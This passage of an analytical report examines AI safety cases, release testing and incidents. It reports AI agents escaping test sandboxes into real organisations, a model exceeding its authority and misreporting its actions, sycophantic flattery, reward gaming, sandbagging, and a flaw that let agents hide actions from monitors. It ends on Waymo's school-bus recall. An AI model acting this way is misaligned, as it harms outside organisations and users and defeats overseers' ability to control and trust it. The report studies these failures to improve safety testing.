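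DeepMind argued that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (roughly, an understanding of what it is and what situation it is in) to cause severe harm in this way. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them. This gives the case some protection against updates, because the conclusion could survive if a later model gained situational awareness but still lacked stealth. In the invented cyber case, by contrast, one failed claim was enough to defeat the main claim.

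Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter any bias among the people who had written the case. They praised DeepMind for publishing its tests and found its reasoning unusually explicit, but they also found important gaps:

- DeepMind didn't make clear whether it had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.
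- It didn't define "severe harm". The reviewers had to supply their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident.
- It didn't specify whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and safeguards.
- It described the use as "internal deployment" without saying whether that meant a few teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

The reviewers also challenged the premise that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm, and gave two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

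The Knight Capital loss is less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike clearly counts as severe on financial grounds. Both incidents were accidents, and they don't prove that a saboteur would have escaped notice. But a saboteur could make a similar change and pass it off as a mistake, which might take much less skill than DeepMind assumed. DeepMind's premise needed more support than its short analogy with human employees.

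The test results supported a narrower conclusion than DeepMind's. The reviewers considered them moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro was less stealthy than top humans on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that this held in real use. DeepMind also hadn't ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

According to the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, if a model stays below the alert threshold for a dangerous capability, DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of tests will also stay below the danger level. The reviewers objected that DeepMind is actively trying to improve some of the abilities in question. Situational awareness and some of the skills that underlie stealth make a product more useful. They want a safety case to state how long it is valid, justify that period, and describe what behaviour would invalidate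 it.

DeepMind's rule could still be reasonable if the alert threshold leaves a large margin and the next tests come soon. But readers need to know the margin and the expected rate of progress to judge this.

DeepMind clarified its main claim for the reviewers before they started, and it later had a chance to comment on a draft. It doesn't appear to have published a reply. The reviewers said the gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

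Their paper is dated 27 April 2026, 13 months after Google first made Gemini 2.5 Pro available. One round of review took about four person-months, so six people working full time would need almost three weeks. A more complete case might take less time, because this team spent part of its time on analyses it would normally expect from the developer. If the team had been in closer contact with the developer, it could also have sent the case back early and asked for the missing documents.

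Much of the missing material could be reused from one version to the next. A definition of severe harm can stay the same for years, and a description of who uses the models and who supervises them needs only occasional corrections. If DeepMind wrote these once, reviewers of the next model could spend most of their time on the new test results.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI started to require more evidence before release after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour (a model acting as its developers intend) throughout training. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller runs supplied some of that evidence. In September it described a compulsory alignment test that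 it had introduced for Astra before wider use inside the company.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, went further by calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability.

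The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the technical guidelines. Developers should review training data partly by hand and use checkpoints from the training run to attack their own sandboxes. They should also track whether the model recognises tests, and set thresholds at which such recognition blocks further progress. The guidelines don't cover internal or public deployment.

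Zvi lists rules for the organisation too, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Before a run, staff should write dissents describing how it could go wrong. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist should all approve the run. Developers should also be able to pause a run or return to an earlier state, and should describe the remaining risks.

A safety case for training has to deal with constant updates, and training may have moved on by the time testers finish with a checkpoint. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) explains that OpenAI handles this partly by depending more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of the model's alignment, and more on alignment as the model gets wider access. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

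Evidence about a sandbox can still apply to later checkpoints because the sandbox stays in place while the model changes. But the sandbox may fail to contain a later model that is better at hacking. OpenAI therefore has teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out of the sandbox.

By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, and it acknowledged that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". It published this the day after releasing GPT-6.2. Its main releases were further apart after the September guidelines than just before them, but there were too few releases to establish a slowdown or its cause.

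The outside assessments that OpenAI agreed to in November are supposed to complement its safety cases. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the four claims that Apollo Research will examine, which concern subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions:

| Claim | What a new model would require |
| --- | --- |
| Training did not reward subversion | A review of the new training data and rewards |
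| Strong tests and attacks do not bring out subversion | New runs of the tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | A new record, which starts empty |
| Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion | A check that the new model's reasoning is still readable |

The right-hand column is an inference from the wording of the claims. If it is correct, none of Apollo's four conclusions will carry over automatically, although its methods should. OpenAI may release several models before Apollo has finished.

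### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the day OpenAI published its guidelines, news broke that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Zvi, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra at being honest about its own actions and staying within its authority. It would go ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

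A safety case based on the claim "no worse than GPT-6 Astra" would have failed on both counts. OpenAI hoped to keep the base model, the version before the later rounds of training, and put it through more reinforcement learning. This would let OpenAI reuse its tests and much of its training work, but it would need new results on honesty and permission because further training can change both.

This is good evidence that test results can stop a release at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence for safety cases, because the published reasons are test results and a simple comparison with the previous model would have revealed the problem.

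Skipping the release was also relatively easy. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business because the unreleased model wouldn't have been good for users. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product as well as a safety problem. It would be harder to hold back an unsafe model that customers liked. OpenAI did release the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, which was closer to that situation.

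### Arguments written to fit the decision

A company that has already decided to release a model can write a safety case to justify the decision. In the invented example, the developer could raise the limit from 10 to 20 after seeing the score of 17. It might have a plausible reason, such as a new study in which beginners did better with a search engine. A reader who saw only the final document wouldn't know that the developer had raised the limit.

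Barrett and colleagues suggest that reviewers write counter-cases, structured arguments that the evidence doesn't justify deployment. OpenAI's written dissents could partly serve the same purpose. But all three required approvers on OpenAI's list are senior employees, and Zvi would add the board and members of the technical staff. He also worries about relying on a list of known risks, and he doubts that following all the guidelines would amount to an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

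Carrying a case over from the previous version offers some protection here, because the developer set the limit of 10 before anyone knew how version 2 would score. If the developer publishes the old case, outsiders will notice if it raises the limit, and it will have to explain why.

A more basic objection is that even an honest safety case may rest on tests that can't support it. David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches. When he left the company in the autumn of 2026, he argued that current tests can't guarantee that a model will behave safely after deployment, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He wants AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's error can't cause a catastrophe.

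Engineers in the industries that safety cases come from don't rely on product tests alone. Barrett and colleagues criticise DeepMind's safety case for having no evidence about the company's procedures and organisation. Such evidence might include how quickly staff respond to alerts and whether they can actually stop a training run. It also carries over to the next version better than test scores do, because it depends less on which model the company is running.

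### When inability runs out

Arguments from inability are attractive because the developer doesn't have to show that the model is well behaved or that its filters work, but they stop holding as models improve. OpenAI had to give up this argument for the most serious cyber risks in August 2026, when it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level.

A safety argument that will expire is still useful until then, as long as the developer has something to replace it with. Lee and colleagues cite a safety case by Clymer and others for safeguards against misuse, which combines threat models, expert attacks and plans for responding to incidents. But such a case can fail even if the model isn't updated, for example if someone publishes a new way around the filters.

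A developer can also argue that its model is able to do harm but won't try. This argument is even harder to carry over, because behaviour can get better from one version to the next, as with Mythos 5.2 in its sandbox, or worse, as with GPT-6.1 Astra. Ability mostly grows, so a developer can roughly estimate when an inability argument will fail. As inability arguments fail, developers will have to rely more on evidence that they can collect only from the new version.

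## What harm has come from gaps between release and testing?

A developer that needs fresh evidence for every version will sometimes release before it has that evidence, or despite evidence of a problem. Since 2025 this has led to a chatbot that encouraged bad decisions and a coding tool that performed worse than usual for weeks. Another chatbot praised Hitler after a change to its instructions. Models have also broken into real organisations while their developers were still testing them. Better preparation would have prevented only some of this harm, so the useful questions in each case are what changed, which test was missing, whether a test built in advance would have caught the fault, and how long the fault stayed live.

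### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

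Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) mentions a Reddit user who wrote that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for encouragement, and ChatGPT gave it. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a small share of such replies could have reached many people. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts gives the number of people harmed.

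The update combined several changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, memory and recent data. One change was to reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user approval has the rest, the honest answer scores higher overall, with 0.74 against 0.66. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, with 0.72 against 0.68, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

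OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's flattery on too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller one of 2 May added that each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. If so, testing each change separately could have missed the problem.

OpenAI did test the combined model. Results generally looked good in its offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions instead of live users, and in a trial with a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users, but the users at risk here were mostly people asking for ordinary advice.

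No release test measured sycophancy, though OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time. Researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't part of the release process. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good results from the user trial.

A test prepared in advance would very probably have caught the fault. It needed only a set of conversations in which a user proposes a bad idea, plus a grader that checks whether the model approves. OpenAI could have built both using the old version. If the old version approved 10% of the time and the new one 30%, the difference would have been obvious after 200 separate conversations with each. But catching the fault would have prevented harm only if OpenAI had let a bad result stop the release. OpenAI already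 had some tests for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, and it used them more to track progress than to block launches.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the damage and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was live for about five days, the last of them with the edited prompt.

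Afterwards OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch even if user trials looked good, and to take its experts' impressions more seriously. It also planned an early trial for users who wanted to give feedback. OpenAI hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It promised to announce even small updates from then on and to list their known limitations.

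### Faults that OpenAI measured before release

An update from October 2026 shows how far those promises go. GPT-6 Luna is the model behind ChatGPT's free and Go plans. On 29 October OpenAI replaced the version of 7 October with one that gives shorter and less flattering answers. The new version made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures, and its scores on health questions fell, Infobae reported:

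| Test | Version of 7 October | Version of 29 October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The fall on MentalHealthBench is probably not just chance. The new version's score has a standard error (its typical random variation) of about 0.97 points. If the old version's standard error is similar, the difference between the two scores is a little over twice the standard error of that difference.

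OpenAI already had test results showing these faults and published them on the day of the release, so building the tests earlier wouldn't have changed anything. In 2025 it had promised to treat hallucination as a possible reason to block a launch, but it released this version anyway. OpenAI could point out that the new version still makes fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August. As with GPT-4.1, whether the new version is better or worse depends on which older model is the baseline.

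The update may still have benefited users overall. Outsiders can see what users lost, but they can't judge how much users gained because OpenAI's announcement, as the website Mixed noted, had no example conversations or comparative results for flattery.

### Grok's old instructions

Changed instructions caused the Grok incident of July 2025. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and it answers users publicly on his social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that Grok depended on and unexpectedly restored retired instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the change was live for 16 hours.

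Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. Its old instructions told it to be blunt and not to worry about offending politically correct people. They also led it to draw on other users' posts, including extremist ones, as Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* explains.

The 16 hours may understate how long the cause was present. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had also edited Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Musk partly blamed the underlying model. According to Maginative, he wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to fix the behaviour through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the foundation model. Both explanations could be right, since an instruction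 can bring out something a model learned in training.

xAI's explanation dealt with the code and not with its tests, so it isn't clear whether a test was missing or xAI skipped one. A few hundred old posts, replayed through the new system, would probably have revealed the fault within minutes. But the test would have had to use the complete live system. If xAI had tested the model with the instructions it meant to use, the model could have passed, because the live system was using different ones.

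An even simpler check would have compared the instructions the live system was using with the approved text. This check needs no AI grader, and a company can have it ready years before the next model.

xAI froze the bot's account on X, though users could still talk to Grok privately. It then removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new system prompt on GitHub. Publishing the prompt lets outsiders spot a deliberate edit, but they would miss a repeat of this accident if the live system was using a different text.

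### Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes to the product. The dates below are Anthropic's, as quoted by gu-log (2026).

| Change | Live in 2026 | Days | What the tests showed before release |
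| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude reasons less by default, for faster answers | 4 March to 7 April | 34 | Slightly worse results on most tasks |
| A bug keeps deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | 15 | No problem |
| An instruction limits final answers to 100 words | 16 to 20 April | 4 | No problem |

At least one fault was live on 41 of the 47 days between 4 March and 20 April. The harm, mostly bad code and wasted time, was much milder than in the GPT-4o case but lasted far longer. On 23 April Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits as compensation.

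The Decoder reported that Anthropic had measured the effect of less reasoning and accepted it in return for faster answers. The tests apparently understated how much users would mind.

The bug affected only sessions that a user had left idle for more than an hour. It got past code review, automated tests and the staff's own use of the tool. Someone could have written a test for idle sessions beforehand, but only if they had thought of that situation. The situation was not unusual. The programmer Simon Willison said he had 11 sessions open when he read Anthropic's explanation, according to devtake's *Anthropic admits three Claude Code bugs quietly tanked quality for six weeks*.

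The word limit is the clearest case of a test suite that was too narrow. After the complaints, broader tests showed a 3% drop in quality on two models. If that means the share of tasks completed fell from 70% to 67%, detecting the drop reliably would take nearly 4,000 tasks with each version, unless both versions did the same tasks. Anthropic could have built a broader suite in advance, and it now plans to run one for each model whenever it edits the system prompt.

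InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff were also using different builds of the tool from the public, so their experience was a poor guide to what users were seeing. The company will now have more of them use the public version. In one of the most detailed complaints from outside the company, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 saved sessions and found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first to editing it straight away. Anthropic's explanation didn't confirm everything in her analysis, but it fits the symptoms she described.

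### Test environments connected to the real world

Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened before the model involved was released to the public. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face and four other services. In four separate incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber evaluations that a testing partner had mistakenly left connected to the internet. AISI reported in August that Mythos 5, which it had deliberately given internet access, took unauthorised actions online during a cyber test. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

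The people affected weren't customers and hadn't agreed to take part in a test. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure hadn't noticed the intrusion, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that by late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. The agents didn't necessarily break into all of them.

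In the cyber evaluations, the danger came from the tests themselves. The tasks, harness and graders were ready in that they ran and produced scores, but the environments weren't safe enough for the models being tested in them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

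A faulty test environment also makes the results harder to interpret. Anthropic's models had been told they had no internet access, but they did. They may have explained away signs that the systems they were attacking were real, and Anthropic was still investigating how much they understood. Their behaviour was reckless either way, but it would be more worrying if they had realised the targets were real.

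### The search through old transcripts

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude might have had internet access. It found three incidents involving six runs, four of which affected the same organisation (Willison, 2026). The six runs amount to about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of them.

Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it used automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. So the evidence was in the company's files for up to three months before anyone found it.

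Even the larger review missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for METR. They showed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into outside systems in January 2026. When Anthropic released the model the next month, it already had this direct evidence of dangerous behaviour but did not find it until about six months later.

The search for such cases eventually covered roughly 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Reading them at one minute each would take a person about 4,000 years of full-time work. Automated review is therefore the only practical option, but its mistakes create further gaps in coverage.

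### When the testing stops

The incidents also interrupted a lot of testing. Anthropic halted the affected cyber evaluations on 23 July, BTW Media reported. The company also paused all external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly its internal ones, while it added protections. Both had resumed by 31 August, the day before Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. For part of the period before that release, outside testers couldn't run cyber evaluations on the new models.

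OpenAI had a similar problem with Astra. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped its frontier models from running code in its research clusters, then decided case by case which workloads could resume. On 18 August, about two weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation workloads were still paused. It was moving safety and alignment work to new, more secure environments first, which reduced the disruption to testing.

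The September incident led OpenAI to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. OpenAI had said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, NPR reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its research environments, and they found ways out of the sandboxes and onto the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before restarting.

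OpenAI kept releasing models during those 11 days, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. It may have finished testing them before testing stopped, or may not have counted them among its most capable models. But stopping tests doesn't automatically stop releases, and if it did, developers would have a strong reason to keep unsafe tests running.

The new protections will slow some future tests. Anthropic now asks partners to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. It also asks them to have the tested model try to escape under close supervision, and to confirm that every task is solvable, because agents facing an impossible task often look for a way around it. A team can check the tasks months ahead, but it can't run the escape attempt until it has the new model. The attempt could take up much of a tester's time if they have three days of access, as AISI had with Opus 4.6.

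### Missing tests, ignored warnings and faulty environments

These failures need different remedies. Starting work earlier helps when a test is missing, as it was for flattery in GPT-4o. In July 2026 OpenAI described another missing test. It had paused its own staff's use of a model built for long tasks because the model took actions that users hadn't authorised. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that existing tests had missed this behaviour, which appeared only once staff used the model in a limited, monitored trial. OpenAI then added new evaluations and restored limited access. Those evaluations would have been hard to build in advance because the failures came from long, open-ended work.

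A separate problem is that someone has to act on warnings that already exist. OpenAI's testers had doubts about GPT-4o. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false alarms. Extra tests could make this worse by producing more flags for the same number of reviewers.

Such a backlog can build up quickly, as it did with Anthropic's training environments, which are simulated tasks, much like test environments, on which a model practises and earns rewards. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing them faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% for broken tasks, misconfiguration or opportunities to cheat. It put the flagged ones back into use only after repairs.

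To see what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved nearly as badly. This is good evidence that faulty training environments can cause the kind of behaviour seen in the summer, but it doesn't prove that they caused the actual incidents. Anthropic presents this only as a partial explanation.

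### Staged release, monitoring and rollback

Some faults will get past any set of tests, so developers also need ways to limit the damage. A staged release would have helped with GPT-4o. OpenAI went from first release to full release in about a day and recognised the problem two days later. If it had stopped at 5% of users until then, roughly 25 million people a week would have been using the faulty version instead of up to 500 million, and 25 million would still have been more than enough to produce complaints.

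A longer trial with a small group of users wouldn't have helped if OpenAI had still measured mainly whether people liked the answers. The company needed to look for flattery or listen to complaints.

After the Claude Code faults, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before it reaches everyone. Even a day or two of soaking would probably have exposed the idle-session bug, provided the testers used the tool as customers do. The 3% drop caused by the word limit would have been much harder to notice this way.

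Monitoring works best on obvious faults. Grok's posts were public and outrageous, and xAI stopped them within a day. The change to Claude Code's reasoning lasted 34 days, partly because a programmer who gets a poor answer can't easily tell whether the model got worse or the problem was harder.

For agents, monitoring has to be much faster. In the system OpenAI described in August, detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a problem. If the alert is among the most serious, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep going for an hour, which is long enough to do a lot of damage.

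Anthropic's new monitor for its evaluations blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is safer for outsiders, but a false alarm ruins a legitimate test run. If the monitor is most likely to flag the most capable attacks, the remaining runs will also make the model look weaker than it is.

The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

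Rollback is useful because developers already know that the old version works reasonably well. It can also help during training. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was gaming its rewards, so it discarded three days of training and restarted from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned to do this. Losing three days of work is much less harmful than finding the same behavior after release.

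Rolling back an update only changes what the model does next. It can't undo a break-in or the effects of bad advice that someone has already acted on, so a developer should rely on it mainly for faults whose early harm is mild or reversible.

### The harm from waiting

A release that comes too late can also hurt people. During OpenAI's tests in September, its agents found a security flaw in Brotli, a tool that many websites and programs use to compress data. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they didn't release a new version until after OpenAI reported the flaw, according to The Straits Times. People using the released version went without the fix for more than seven months.

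Safety testing didn't cause that delay, but a rule that every update must wait for a full assessment would cause similar ones. OpenAI's edit to GPT-4o's system prompt that Sunday night was itself an update, and testing it for a week would have kept the more harmful version in use for that time. The October update to GPT-6 Luna is harder to judge. More time might have let OpenAI correct the new factual errors, but free users would have kept the more flattering version in the meantime.

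Suppose a flaw in a chatbot's safety filter lets through ten dangerous answers a day, and the developer has a fix. Testing the fix fully would take seven days, during which 70 more would get through. There is a 5% chance that the untested fix has a fault of its own, which would let through 400 dangerous answers before anyone noticed. Skipping the test would therefore let through 20 dangerous answers on average (0.05 × 400), compared with 70 from waiting, so the developer should release the fix after a quick check and finish testing while it is live. Waiting would make sense only if the chance of a serious fault were above 17.5% (70 ÷ 400).

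The same reasoning usually supports delaying an update for testing if it only changes a chatbot's personality. If the old version is working well, users lose very little by keeping it for another week.

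## How are updates to self-driving cars and medical software tested?

Companies that run driverless taxis or sell diagnostic software also update machine-learning systems regularly. Releasing an update before finishing its tests is much harder to justify in these fields, because a fault could injure someone or leave an illness undetected. The companies can write many of their tests long before an update exists because they know what the system has to do.

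### How Waymo tests a release

Waymo runs taxis without human drivers in several US cities. Its software only has to work under stated conditions, such as certain streets and times of day, which engineers call the operational design domain. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes tests in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads. The tests check whether the car avoids crashes, completes its trips and obeys traffic rules.

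For the simulations, Waymo records a car's sensor data on the road or in scenes staged on a test track, then feeds it to the new software to see what the car would do. Engineers can also invent a scenario and generate its sensor data, which helps with situations that are hard to stage.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo tests its driving system in emergencies that someone else causes, such as a driver running a red light at speed. The scenarios come from records of human crashes and near-crashes, Waymo's own test driving, and experts' knowledge of the product and the area. Waymo keeps adding new scenarios.

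Waymo's software has to do at least as well as a simulated human driver who is unimpaired and always watching the danger, which no real person does all the time. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the simulated driver prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when it replaced the driver who had to react. Waymo also makes the test harder to pass by simulating this driver braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counting only the best outcome.

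Waymo groups scenarios by the type of conflict and who else is involved, then makes the comparison separately for each group, so a good overall result can't hide a failure with cyclists.

A company can also run its previous release through the same scenarios to look for regressions. Comparing each release with human drivers guards against a slow decline, as comparing a language model with a fixed older version does. The human standard stays useful for longer than an older version would because people don't become much better drivers from one year to the next.

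In 2022, Waymo aimed to finish these collision tests within several weeks of choosing a candidate release. That is about the time between two of OpenAI's main releases in the autumn of 2026, even though Waymo had a large scenario library and a simulator.

After simulation, Waymo tests new software on a 113-acre closed course on a former air force base in California before its fleet gets it (Waymo, 2020). Mistakes there are less dangerous than on a busy street. The software then drives on public roads with trained specialists in the driver's seat. When a specialist takes over, Waymo can simulate what the software would have done next to check whether the specialist prevented a crash. In 2021, Waymo's cars drove more than 2.7 million miles in San Francisco with specialists at the wheel (Waymo, 2022).

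Driverless service starts in a small area and expands as evidence accumulates. Waymo said in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Showers Us With More Information On Driving Simulation* (2026) that by February 2026 its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver and billions more in simulation. That is at least ten simulated miles for every real one.

### From the road back to the safety case

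Waymo (2025) lists twelve criteria for deciding whether its software is ready, because no single measure is enough. It also uses the results in its safety case. Waymo (2023) says it repeats the assessment when circumstances change, such as when it enters a new city or adds a new type of vehicle.

Events on the road can also force a company to revisit its safety case. Waymo collects possible safety problems from its cars, staff, passengers and the public, and refers serious ones to a board of executives. Suppose Waymo claims in its safety case that its cars always wait for a stopped school bus, because they did so in 2,000 simulated stops. If a car then drives past a stopped bus, the claim is false as written. The company has to find out whether the software changed, the simulated stops were unrealistic or the claim was too broad. Until it knows, it can keep its cars away from schools at the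 start and end of the school day.

Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, say that many carmakers still write the safety argument at the end, when engineers tend to build it around whatever evidence they already have. They propose starting the argument with the design and revising it while the cars are in service. They call a public road an "open context" because nobody can fully specify it in advance. That limits what Waymo can prepare for, even though its task is well defined.

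### The school-bus recall

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus until it has finished loading or unloading children. Waymo's cars were supposed to do the same, but they also had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The two rules did not conflict until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. The software then sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, attributes the fault to the combination of the new release and the existing feature.

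The dates below come from that filing and two other documents. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) opened the regulator's investigation, and *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) is a letter to Waymo from the Austin school district (Austin ISD).

| Date in 2025 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Mid-September | Most of the fleet gets the August release |
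| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring picks up the first known case; in Atlanta, a car drives around a bus while children are getting off |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation because of a media report about Atlanta |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release |
| 5 November | The fix starts to reach cars, and Waymo assures Austin that updates are in place |
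| 17 November | All affected cars have the fix |
| 20 November | Austin counts 19 violations since the school year began, five of them after Waymo's assurance |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault and reported no collisions. In one of the Austin cases, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

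Eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the rollout. Once Waymo decided to release the fix, it tested it and got it to the first cars within six days. Most of the delay came earlier, in noticing that violations had become more frequent and looking for the cause.

The cars already had the new software, so the recall did not change them. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, had emailed Waymo on behalf of NHTSA on 24 November to ask whether a fix existed and whether a recall would follow. Waymo's safety board decided to issue a recall eight days later.

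Some of the five violations after Waymo's assurance may have involved cars that hadn't yet received the fix. But the problem continued into the new year. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin's count had reached 23 by late January and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine cases since May 2025. Any Atlanta cases before the August release must have had another cause.

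A violation on 12 January shows why changing the driving software wasn't enough. An empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a question to a remote human assistant, asking whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. These are preliminary findings from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents. Human drivers in five other vehicles also passed the bus.

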